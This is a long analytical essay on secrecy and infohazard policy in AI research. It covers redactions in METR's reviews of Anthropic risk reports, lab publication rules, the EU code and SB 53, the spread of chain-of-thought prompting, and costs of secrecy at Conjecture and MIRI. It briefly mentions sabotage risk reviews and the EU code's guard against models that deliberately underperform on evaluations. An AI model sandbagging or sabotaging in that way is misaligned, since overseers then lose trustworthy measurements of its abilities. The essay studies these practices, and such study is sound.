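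For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so the reviewers could see what was withheld from the public. They admitted that their practices would not work if a developer tried to manipulate the review. METR (2026) again saw the full text of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and described the redactions in its review.

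A company can also leave evidence out without redacting anything, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of a report's openness. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about automated research and found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. But the risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the models. Anthropic summarised the results, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the rest.

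METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. It could not make the same statement about Anthropic in November.

### Publication rules at the laboratories

Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. Its staff added on LessWrong that no area of research was automatically safe to publish, so the company also decided case by case whether to publish alignment work. Outsiders don't know how often its infohazard review stops a paper or what standard the reviewers apply.

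In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish and could embargo generative AI papers it considered strategic for six months. The researchers said the aim was to protect Google's competitive position. But a group worried only about acceleration might also delay its papers by six months, so an outsider could not have inferred the reason from the delay.

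### What METR saw at Anthropic

The fullest public example of this kind of withholding is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

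*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic showed it. The list includes measurements from several stages of training, the computation each used, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

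METR controlled its conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, and it reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR included a table of what it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

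According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better training methods had become), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These don't necessarily describe methods, but an estimate that one kind of improvement has helped far more than another would show a rival where to look, which makes it an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense.

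Readers can still see the benchmark evidence. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A reader with only these figures could believe that Anthropic had hardly sped up. The redacted evidence might rule that out, but readers can't check it, and METR acknowledged that they had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

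METR has a good reputation, but it faces conflicts of interest. It recognised that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had given a more general reason for not relying on an evaluator's word. Writing in a personal capacity after moving to METR, Cotra pointed out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI might escape human control. Financial auditors can keep a client's books private because everyone knows the accounting rules they apply. AI evaluators are still working out their rules, and other researchers can't help without seeing the evidence.

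### Safety or business

In a post that Brinsa describes, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could also show other laboratories how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

These reasons are hard to separate because a technique that helps a rival catch up harms Anthropic's business and speeds up AI at the same time. An outsider can learn more from cases where the two motives would lead a company to behave differently:

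| What the company has | If it only wants to avoid acceleration | If it only wants to protect its business |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A faster way to train models | Withhold | Withhold |
| An impressive result that would spur rivals on | Withhold | Publish |
| An embarrassing fact with no technical use | Publish | Withhold |
| A safety technique that also wins customers | Usually publish | Withhold |

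Most of Anthropic's known redactions belong in the top row, so they reveal nothing about its motive. Its August 2026 risk report is more informative. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, as Brinsa recounts, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from one indicator in the private report that the factor was 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

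Fear of acceleration is a weak reason for leaving the sentence out, since the public version already said that AI was speeding up research a lot and a rival could do very little with the missing sentence. An innocent explanation is that the public wording matched Anthropic's best guess. Its central estimate was slightly below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low.

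Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Nobody could learn how to train a model from that figure, though it might embarrass a company that emphasizes safety. But METR had not reached any conclusion on the matter, and there are many ordinary reasons to drop part of an eleven-week project.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, later tried to get the missing evidence by asking Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), who heads the company's operations in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, calling the information "highly commercially sensitive" and saying it could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the refusal made METR's work hard to verify and described the decision as a trade-off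 that Anthropic was still assessing.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that this reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. That goes further than the evidence allows, because a company that cared only about safety might also have refused. But Byrne then asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, which is a better test of Anthropic's priorities. A committee does not train models, so sharing the report with it would speed up AI only if someone leaked it. If eleven people read the report and each is 99% likely to keep it secret, Conjecture's formula gives about a 90% chance that all of them do. Anthropic could reasonably decide that a 10% risk is too high, but it would have to explain why it could trust METR's staff and not the committee.

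Mowshowitz, who wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Evaluators could also judge each redaction themselves. METR has seen the hidden material and could state which parts would help a rival and which would merely embarrass Anthropic. It is currently allowed to say whether a redaction mattered to its conclusions, which is useful but does not tell readers whether the redaction was justified.

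### What the rules require

Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign the safety chapter agree to test their most advanced models with elicitation that is at least state of the art. They must guard against drawing out too little of a model's ability and against models that deliberately underperform. They must also match the elicitation skills of people likely to misuse the model, so a developer can't test with a plain prompt if criminals would use a sophisticated agent.

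The developer reports its methods to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. It must explain how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how it elicited the model's abilities, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. The AI Office can ask for more. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer may remove sensitive commercial information. The code gives one regulator the kind of prompts and transcripts that ARC Evals withheld from everyone in 2023, while other readers have about as much access as before.

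California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. They may redact these documents for reasons that include protecting trade secrets and public safety, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and justify removing it, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the full text for five years. A developer therefore has to say whether a redaction protects its business or the public, though it can claim both.

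## Whether withholding reduced spillover

Readers of a redacted report at least learn that a company withheld something. When a safety group keeps a prompting method secret, outsiders usually see nothing, so it is hard to find out whether the secrecy helped. Withholding reduces spillover only if capabilities researchers get the method later than they otherwise would have. Even a well-kept secret has no effect if they already had the method or would have ignored it.

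### Why a delay is hard to see

If a group finds a prompt in January and says nothing, and a large laboratory publishes the same prompt in October, the group can claim to have delayed its spread by at most nine months. The true delay could be zero, because the laboratory may have been using the prompt in private since the previous year, or may have been so uninterested that it would have overlooked a post in January. To find the true delay, somebody would have to know how people would have reacted if the group had posted the prompt.

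Medical researchers handle this problem with a comparison group. To do the same here, a safety group would have to collect a few dozen new methods, publish half of them at random, and measure how long capabilities researchers took to adopt each one. Safety groups are unlikely to do this, because the random selection could require them to publish methods they consider dangerous.

The secrets that outsiders hear about are also a skewed sample. People often reveal an old secret after somebody else has published the idea, so failures of withholding are more likely to come to light than successes. If nobody else ever finds a method, the group may have hidden something valuable, or the method may not have been much good.

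The overall pace of AI progress also does not show whether withholding reduced spillover. Conjecture remarked that other developers kept releasing more capable models after it adopted its policy, but they might have released better ones if they had known what it withheld. A useful test requires a single method that appeared many times on known dates, and chain of thought is the best-documented example.

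### Who found chain of thought, and when

Chain of thought is older than GPT-3. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano cited a proposal he had discussed in 2016, in which trained models use chain of thought and split up tasks to solve harder problems. In 2017 Ling and colleagues trained a program to explain its working on algebra problems. Christiano also reported that people inside OpenAI discussed chain of thought before the company trained GPT-3. So OpenAI, the developer best placed to use the idea, already had it by the time outsiders had anything to withhold.

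The *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, a reading list on gwern's website, traces the first public examples of step-by-step prompting to players of the game AI Dungeon, who shared discoveries on the anonymous message board 4chan. The game's strongest mode ran on GPT-3, which got most simple multiplication wrong. Players found that it did better if a character in the story talked through the problem step by step. The directory also lists two Twitter posts from 17 July 2020 and a third from that year, whose author had GPT-3 write an "internal monologue" in parentheses.

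| When | Who | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before GPT-3's training | OpenAI staff | Discussed the idea inside the company |
| By mid-July 2020 | AI Dungeon players | Had characters work through sums, and posted the results |
| February 2021 | Reynolds and McDonell | Published prompts that ask a model to split a problem into steps |
| By about October 2021 | Nye and colleagues | Described a "scratchpad" for intermediate results |
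| January 2022 | Wei and colleagues | Put worked solutions in the prompt and measured the gain on standard tests |
| May 2022 | Kojima and colleagues | Got much of the gain from one sentence |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | Released o1, a model trained to reason in steps |

The scratchpad date comes from gwern's newsletter *October 2021 News* (2021), which linked to the paper. For the last row, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) also describes specially trained reasoning models as still new in 2024.

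The 2022 papers reported large gains. For example, the biggest version of Google's PaLM went from 18% to 57% on GSM8K when the prompt included worked solutions. These results are now only of historical interest, because school mathematics problems are no longer hard for leading models.

Academic work could easily have arrived at the same technique if AI Dungeon had never existed. Wei and colleagues credited Ling and colleagues' work from 2017 with pioneering the use of written explanations for mathematics problems. The entries in the table are therefore not necessarily one idea passed from group to group, although the title of Reisner's 2026 article, *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*, encourages that reading.

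### One group that stayed quiet

EleutherAI, the volunteer community Leahy co-founded, apparently tried to keep chain of thought secret. Leahy said in 2022 that it had found at least two capability advances before anyone else and had kept them secret. One was chain of thought, which it published later. This is the closest case in the history to a direct test of withholding a prompting method.

The claim "before anyone else" is hard to believe because players were posting examples by mid-July 2020, when EleutherAI had only just formed, and OpenAI's staff had discussed the idea even earlier. The claim of secrecy also seems to conflict with the community's own account. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) wrote that it did its research "entirely in public", so that anyone could watch and contribute at every stage. Both accounts may be right if a few members held back particular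 findings from an otherwise open project.

EleutherAI's silence can't have changed much, because anyone who wanted the method could find it on a message board. Christiano recalled "several" independent discoveries in GPT-3's first two months. If there were four, someone found the method about every 15 days. If the first finder had kept quiet, the public would have waited roughly 15 more days. Perhaps only two of the four worked alone, since players read the same threads, in which case the expected wait is 30 days.

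That estimate assumes discoveries arrive at a steady rate and everyone else publishes. It applies to a method that many users were likely to stumble on, not to one that would have taken a single obsessive user a year to find. But a group usually can't tell which kind of method it has. EleutherAI, for example, seems to have believed it was first when it wasn't.

### Eighteen months in the open

The other surprise is that publishing chain of thought had little effect at first. Most machine learning researchers took no notice of it during the 18 months or so between the Twitter posts of July 2020 and Wei and colleagues' paper.

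One of the prompts that Kojima and colleagues tested was "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", which came from Reynolds and McDonell's paper of February 2021. Reynolds and McDonell had not measured its effect. It scored 72.2% on the arithmetic set MultiArith, close to the 78.7% of the now famous "Let's think step by step." So a prompt that captured most of the gain had been in print for 15 months before anyone published a score for it. (The model that Kojima and colleagues used was newer, so the prompt would probably have done worse when it first appeared.)

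Christiano thought that chain of thought failed to spread because few people had access to GPT-3 and because the method did not yet work very well. The timing only partly supports the first reason. OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021, two months before Wei and colleagues' paper. This reduced the number of outsiders who could experiment, although players could use GPT-3 through AI Dungeon from the summer of 2020. It did not hold back the researchers best placed to develop the idea, because OpenAI's researchers already had access and Wei and colleagues worked at Google, which had large models of its own.

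There is better evidence that the models were too weak. EleutherAI tested GPT-3 on nested arithmetic, such as (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1, where a solver has to work from the inside out. In one condition the prompt contained ten examples with only the final answers, and in the other the examples showed every step. The more layers of nesting, the more operations the model had to carry out in order:

| Layers of nesting | Correct when answering directly | Correct when writing each step |
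| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15% | 66% |
| 2 | 4% | 39% |
| 3 | 2% | 17% |

The experimenters also checked whether the model benefited only from the extra computation a longer text allows. They padded the direct version with spaces to match the length of the worked one, and accuracy at one layer fell slightly, to 14%. The content of the steps evidently mattered, which agrees with what Wei and colleagues later found when they replaced the reasoning with dots.

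These gains are large, but they are on arithmetic that a pocket calculator does perfectly. On MathQA, a set of word problems with five possible answers each, GPT-3 scored 20.8% with plain examples and 22.5% with explanations, while guessing would score 20%. EleutherAI suspected that the dataset's explanations were too messy and skipped the difficult steps of turning words into calculations. Wei and colleagues wrote their examples by hand, so cleaner examples may account for part of the improvement by 2022. Better models probably account for more of it, since even good examples helped only the largest models.

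Early versions of chain-of-thought prompting were also hard to copy. In 2020 a LessWrong user got GPT-3 to add up a list by having it break the job into parts. The user thought any patient reader could reproduce this in an hour, but admitted to nearly giving up several times while looking for the right prompts. A reader who pasted in the opening question got a useless answer that named a made-up function, and asked whether there was a tutorial. The technique became easy to copy only after there were models that would do it in response to a one-sentence prompt.

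Christiano's explanation also lacked a convincing score on a test that researchers cared about. GSM8K appeared only in late 2021, and within months Wei and colleagues had used it to show a gain that was hard to dismiss as a trick from a game. A safety group deciding what to withhold might therefore worry less about publishing a prompt's wording than about publishing a careful measurement of its effect. This makes withholding awkward for evaluators, whose job is to produce such measurements.

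### Did the slow spread slow AI down?

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) drew a different lesson from the same history. It argued that the delay between a small circle around AI Dungeon discovering chain of thought and the method becoming widely known "drastically slowed down progress". Once the method was well known, laboratories began training models to use it. If the company was right, keeping such ideas obscure is very valuable.

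A former DeepMind alignment researcher, commenting on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, asked why Conjecture believed this. Another commenter thought the delay had almost no effect, because researchers who want a model to do mathematics will naturally try asking it to show its work, and the method took off when models became good enough. Conjecture replied that it had heard from several sources that people kept the idea from spreading for a significant time. Some people may have tried to do so, but others were posting the idea on open forums, so secrecy can't have been the main cause of the gap.

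The formula for acceleration from earlier, d = T × s/(1 + s), gives an idea of what the gap could have been worth. T is about 550 days, and s is the fraction by which the method speeds up AI research:

| Speed-up from chain of thought (s) | Delay from 550 days of obscurity (d) |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 5 days |
| 10% | 50 days |
| 50% | 183 days |

Even these are upper limits, which would be reached only if the models of 2020 could have made full use of the method. Withholding it could have caused a "drastic" slowdown only if the method offered a speed-up of around 50%, and a prompt that barely helped with word problems at the time could not have provided that.

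Conjecture also argued that small early gains compound. Its example was a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment, growing at 20% a year. After ten years, the $2 billion becomes $12.4 billion (2 × 1.2¹⁰). But if all other investment in AI grows at the same rate, the extra money remains the same share of the total.

The commenter from DeepMind made the general point using exponential growth. If capability C grows as C₀eᵏᵗ, a discovery that multiplies it by 1 + g brings every later level forward by ln(1 + g)/k, no matter when the discovery occurs. If capability doubles every year, for example, a 10% improvement saves about 50 days. Someone else in the discussion thought early gains might matter more if progress is faster than exponential. That is possible, but Conjecture did not offer such a model.

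Later events supported Conjecture on a separate point, the importance of training models to use chain of thought. One critic doubted in 2023 that such training had done much, since ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming model Codex did not depend on it, but o1 and its successors have since made its importance clear. Still, o1 appeared more than two and a half years after Wei and colleagues' paper, even though the method was public throughout that time. Developers were evidently waiting for stronger models and better training methods, so another year or two of obscurity before 2022 would probably not have delayed them much.

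### Credit for branching interfaces

If publishing Loom's design sped up capabilities research, later work that branches over a model's outputs might acknowledge Loom. Research on chain of thought is a point of comparison, because Kojima and colleagues credited Reynolds and McDonell for the prompt they borrowed.

The evidence of spillover is much weaker for interfaces. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao et al., 2023) describes a program that explores several lines of a model's reasoning at once. It credits Newell, Shaw and Simon, who in the 1950s described problem solving as a search through a tree of possibilities. OpenAI let ChatGPT users branch their conversations in September 2025, saying that people had asked for it. Neither explanation involves Loom. Loom's clearest descendant is Clément's coloom, which is named after it, but coloom came from the same community of base-model users and so isn't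 evidence of spillover.

Credit is weak evidence of influence. Researchers can pick up an idea from a screenshot and forget where they saw it, or cite a paper they found only after finishing their own work. Independent discovery is also plausible, since people who write with a language model soon want to keep two versions of a passage. One reader of *Cyborgism* recalled doing something similar with git, which programmers use to keep parallel versions of their code. Academic researchers were also building interfaces. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* includes *AI Chains*, a 2021 paper by Wu and colleagues about linking prompts so that people can understand and control the result.

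There is no sign that the published interface work spread far into capabilities research, but that possibility cannot be ruled out. If the work had little influence, there is less value in keeping later versions closed, because the researchers the community worried about were not paying attention to the open version.

### How long a prompting secret keeps its value

A secret prompt loses its value when models no longer need it, even if nobody leaks it. Chain of thought is again the best example. In early 2022, a user who didn't know to ask for steps missed nearly all of the benefit. By 2026, such a user missed only about a sixth of it (2.7/16.0 ≈ 17%), judging by Ariel and colleagues' results for their most accurate model.

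If the secret's value had declined smoothly, it would have halved about every 19 months. That figure is only a rough guide, because the decline was not smooth and the calculation compares different generations of models. More realistically, a group that hid chain of thought in mid-2020 would have spent about 18 months guarding a technique that helped mostly with toy problems. The secret would then have been very valuable for two or three years, and it would have lost most of its value after 2024, when developers began to sell models trained to reason.

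The prompt became worthless to know because developers already knew it. If everybody had kept quiet, models might not have learned to write out steps so soon. DeepSeek's designers already had the idea when they trained R1-Zero, since the format they required included a place for the model to reason before answering. R1-Zero was therefore not a rediscovery, even though DeepSeek did not grade its reasoning.

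Other prompting methods may become obsolete faster because they suit a particular model. For example, the muddled prompts that Janus could use with earlier base models often failed on GPT-4's base model. People keep finding new tricks, though, and Leviathan and colleagues reported in 2025 that repeating a prompt improves the performance of models that are not reasoning. Keeping such a trick secret should become less valuable as people use reasoning models for more tasks.

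Branching interfaces seem to stay useful longer than prompts. The basic design dates from 2020, and Clément thought it worth rebuilding in 2026. A developer can train a model to write out its steps, but a person who wants to steer the text still needs a way to see the alternatives. That might have made interfaces better candidates for secrecy than prompts, but the main design has been public for most of that time.

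### Conjecture and the base-model users

An outsider can't calculate the delay from Conjecture's secrecy without knowing what the company kept secret and when it made each discovery. If it had no secret prompting methods, there is no delay to measure for prompting. If it had any good secrets about training, they could have stayed unknown to others for years.

A group that withholds a method can still keep a record that others can check later. On the day of the discovery, it writes up the method and publishes a cryptographic hash of the document, a short string of characters computed from the text. Nobody can recover the method from the hash, but the group can later release the document and prove that it existed on that date. If somebody else publishes the same idea, the gap between the two dates is the longest delay that withholding could have caused. Ten such gaps would be better evidence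 about the rate of independent discovery than all the arguments about chain of thought.

Former Conjecture staff could still do something similar by comparing the dates on old project documents with later papers, if they got the unanimous consent the company's rules require.

The main idea of base model users was already public when *Cyborgism* proposed soft barriers, so withholding could delay only later improvements. No public list gives the date of each improvement, and an outsider would have to identify them before measuring any delay.

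## What secrecy cost alignment researchers

When a method is kept secret, alignment researchers can't use it or offer criticism to the people who found it. The most detailed complaint about these problems comes from Millidge, whose 2023 essay proposed four conditions for calling something infohazardous. In it, Millidge described entering AI safety largely persuaded that dangerous ideas should stay secret, then turning against the practice after seeing how it worked.

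### How an untested idea becomes a secret

Suppose a researcher at a safety group has an idea that would make models much more capable if it worked. The researcher treats it as an infohazard and tells almost nobody, so nobody points out its flaws. Searching the literature to see whether the idea is new takes days, which seems a waste to someone who doesn't plan to pursue it. Testing it is fiddly, and colleagues may disapprove of anything that looks like capabilities research. The group therefore ends up keeping the idea secret as dangerous before anyone knows whether it is new or works.

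Most such ideas don't work. Millidge repeatedly found that alarming secrets were published techniques, which few people used because their results were mixed. Even an idea missing from the literature may be a known failure, because researchers can rarely publish negative results. A doctoral student may have tried it and given up without leaving a record.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a group has 50 alarming ideas in a year, of which 10 are new and five of those work. If the group searches for prior work and tests its ideas, it ends the year with five secrets. If it does neither, it ends with 50 secrets and believes it makes a dangerous discovery nearly every week. It will then probably tighten its rules, which makes outside correction even less likely.

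Millidge thought status made this worse. A person who claims to have an infohazard appears brilliant and responsible, and nobody can show the idea is worthless without hearing it. Millidge compared this to a market in which traders cannot bet against an overpriced asset. Access to secrets can also become a mark of rank, and leaders can defend a decision by citing reasons they cannot share. Most of this can happen without bad intent, but Millidge warned that a manipulative manager could use the same rules to stop employees from comparing what they know.

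A common remedy is to share everything with a small group of trusted people. Millidge expected such a group to be overloaded and doubted that it would produce most of the ideas the field needs. Einstein was a patent clerk when he did his early work, which he could not have done if physics research had circulated only among professors at a few elite universities. One LessWrong commenter offered Claude Shannon as a counterexample, since he developed the central results of information theory with little help and surprised nearly everyone. Fields probably differ, but prompting seems closer to what Millidge described, because AI Dungeon players were among the first to find chain of thought, and no safety group would have counted them as trusted experts.

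Prompting methods are easy to test, so a group has little excuse for keeping an untested one secret. It is harder to check whether a prompting method is new than whether a training technique is, because the earlier description may be in a chat log or a forum thread. EleutherAI apparently believed it had found chain of thought first, which is the kind of mistake Millidge had in mind.

All of this comes from one insider, Millidge, who did not name the organisations involved, count the episodes or estimate how long secrecy delayed any project. The mechanisms are plausible and consistent with one another, but we cannot infer from them how much time alignment research lost.

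### Conjecture blamed polishing and fundraising

In its November 2022 retrospective, Conjecture judged that most of its work had made no meaningful progress on alignment, and it gave quite different reasons for this. It had spent too long polishing a paper on interpreting neural networks, and months of work on a theory of language models as simulators had produced one main essay, by Janus. Fundraising took up senior staff's time, and for a few months the company shaped its research so that funders could follow it more easily. It also admitted that it had not wanted to embarrass itself.

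The retrospective mentions the infohazard policy as something the company had done, not as a cause of delay. After moving to shorter projects, the interpretability team learned more in two months than in the previous six, and the policy was in force throughout, which counts mildly against Millidge's view. Conjecture also thought it had spent too much effort responding to feedback on the interpretability paper, which is nearly the opposite of Millidge's complaint.

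This evidence is limited because the projects Conjecture discussed were ones it had published, so they were the least likely to have suffered from secrecy. Conjecture had also just urged others to adopt its policy, which gave it a reason not to blame the policy. But the retrospective shows that a safety group can be slow for ordinary reasons, so an outsider who sees few publications should not assume secrecy is responsible.

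### A plan that outsiders could not assess

The harm to outside criticism is easier to see in Conjecture's next research plan, announced in February 2023. *Cognitive Emulation* proposed building AI systems whose abilities people could predict and limit, as a simpler step than fully aligning a very powerful system. The company held back most technical details because other developers were racing to build more powerful AI.

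*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, written anonymously that June, took Conjecture's aim to be AI that reasons in human-like ways instead of reaching good answers by alien means. It argued that the project would take enormous effort and talent, so its chances of success depended on how Conjecture planned to carry it out. Conjecture withheld those details. The critique asked for more technical detail unless Conjecture had specific infohazards in mind, in which case it suggested showing the plan to a few trusted safety researchers.

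Conjecture complained in its reply that the critics had not engaged with its current direction. The critics answered that there was little public information about that direction. Both statements were accurate. Secrecy can stall an argument in this way, because the company could dismiss criticism of its old work as out of date, and nobody outside had enough information to criticise the new work.

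Conjecture did accept some scrutiny. It invited questions, had a standing offer to debate in public, and was willing to publish old discussions with funders if the other participants agreed. It described those discussions as a deeper audit than almost any other safety organisation had undergone. Outsiders had also reviewed *Cognitive Emulation* before publication, as the infohazard policy required. But none of this gave the critics the technical plan, and the reviewers' comments were not public.

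A defender of Conjecture argued that people should not judge it on its early output, because it was trying many ideas in the hope that one would succeed. Another commenter asked how funders were supposed to choose among groups that say this. Funders could usually judge a group by the quality of its plan instead, but Conjecture's plan was secret.

*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) set out a public plan in December 2024, about 21 months after the first announcement. That gap doesn't show how long secrecy delayed criticism, because some of the plan may not have existed in 2023, and the trusted reviewers may have raised the important objections privately. Measuring the delay would require knowing when each part was ready for criticism and whether later critics found a flaw that the early reviewers had missed.

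### MIRI's two years of private research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares was then executive director, had earlier tried a broader form of secrecy. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, and that it would usually do so for a specific expected safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction Axios had seen.

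MIRI was looking for clearer basic concepts for building AI that people can direct, and could not predict what others might do with them. Soares said MIRI should spread its results widely if they were like interval arithmetic, which calculates upper and lower limits for an answer and makes a computation more trustworthy but no faster. The results might instead be like probability theory. A programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability theory, but researchers would have struggled to invent such classifiers without it. A concept of that kind might help capabilities research many years later.

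MIRI listed what it expected to lose:

- chances to try out and recruit new researchers
- progress that other groups could have made with its ideas
- advice from researchers elsewhere
- donations from people who could no longer see its work
- time and goodwill spent on keeping secrets

The organization expected these losses to be substantial, but still predicted that secrecy would significantly speed up its research overall. Its researchers had been avoiding whole areas of thought because an idea there might turn out to be dangerous. If their work stayed private, they could explore an idea first and decide later whether to publish it. They also wouldn't have to spend time explaining half-formed thoughts to people who had little use for them.

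Millidge's account leaves out this serious argument. Secrecy might give a group more ideas while making bad ones harder to catch. MIRI's evidence was that researchers reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and at closed retreats. But small retreats seem to help people think for reasons other than secrecy. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) observed that they often produce unusually good conversations, and presumed that much of this comes from their novelty and fixed length. A fair test would have compared closed retreats with open ones.

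The 2020 update also reported that the private research Soares cared about most had "largely failed", and that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. He did not mention secrecy, and the failure alone doesn't show that secrecy was the cause, since ambitious open research often fails too. The research had also begun in 2017, before the policy.

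The outcome doesn't refute the predicted speed-up either, because a project can move faster and still fail. MIRI published no measure of its speed, but it reported that after the pandemic scattered its staff to quieter places, the new arrangements shortened their feedback cycles, and that the biggest resulting change in direction was dropping the 2017 research. If faster feedback from colleagues helped the staff see that the work was failing, outside criticism might have helped earlier, though it might also have been too shallow to help.

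Secrecy seems to have cost MIRI little in donations, although lost funding was one of the harms it had feared. It raised about $6.4 million in 2020 and decided not to hold its usual winter fundraiser. Donors were apparently willing to support work they could not see, at least from an organisation they already knew.

Secrecy continued to hurt other researchers after the project failed. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complained that for some areas of research, nobody really knew what MIRI had tried or why it had failed. Someone starting on the same problem could spend a year on an approach that MIRI had already abandoned. Millidge's point about unpublished failures applies here, with secrecy as one more reason not to publish them.

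AI companies may now hold a larger store of hidden results. Tan (2026), in *Writing*, suspected that they have an "internal warehouse" of alignment science that they can never publish because it is too close to their training secrets. That is a guess, but the two do overlap, because a company that learns how to shape a model's motives also learns something about how to train a better product.

### Criticism that came late

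A later project at MIRI is the closest thing to a recorded delay. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a LessWrong dialogue, Kwa described a year on a team that grew from three people to six. Soares advised the team one week in every six but withheld most of his detailed ideas because they were close to capabilities insights. He thought the team could do good work without those ideas if it was good at research.

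The team's main worry was that Soares's way of thinking would spread to other alignment researchers, and from them to OpenAI. A way of thinking is hard to delimit, so before sharing an insight, members would have had to work out which of his ideas it came from. In practice, this discouraged them from sharing anything. Late in the project they talked to Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, who pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left earlier if the conversation had happened sooner.

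Kwa worked full time for about six months and quarter time for about six more, equivalent to about 7.5 months of full-time work. If the same criticism had come after three months, it could have saved one researcher at most 4.5 months of full-time work. This estimate doesn't account for anything Kwa learned by staying. No other account of secrecy in AI safety comes as close to quantifying its effects.

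Kwa's teammates did not all blame secrecy. Jeremy Gillen found the rules basically reasonable and thought trouble communicating with Soares had slowed the team by about half. Peter Barnett thought the team had often lost months on work that Soares did not consider promising. Everyone seemed to agree that more research experience would have helped.

The members may also have followed a stricter rule than Soares intended. Kwa believed they needed Soares's approval to share his ideas outside the team. Soares later said that he had left these decisions to the judgement of Vivek Hebbar, the member with whom he had made the agreement, and that the others might not have known this. If so, a one-page written agreement might have prevented some of the trouble.

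Kwa suggested keeping such work public until the team produced something impressive, then going private. This suits research in which a breakthrough takes many steps, but it is riskier for prompting, where the first impressive result may be a transcript that anyone can copy.

### When newcomers depend on a few gatekeepers

People who work on preventing engineered pandemics have dealt with secrecy for longer than alignment researchers have. One of them complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that Open Philanthropy's staff effectively controlled recruitment into the part of the field associated with effective altruism. The staff were especially cautious about infohazards and had very little time, so newcomers had few chances to learn how the staff judged risks and no good way to challenge those judgements.

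This quickly becomes a bottleneck. In a hypothetical case where three experts each spare two hours a week and 100 newcomers each need five hours, the last newcomer waits about 83 weeks (500/6). A fourth expert would only cut the wait to about 63 weeks.

In the meantime, according to the complaint, some newcomers focus on the few projects that everyone considers safe to discuss, such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light, and neglect others. The secrecy also makes those projects harder to defend. High-end respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion at $500 each, or roughly $8 billion a year, since they last around five years. A government would want to know which threat justifies that spending, and a detailed answer might itself be an infohazard.

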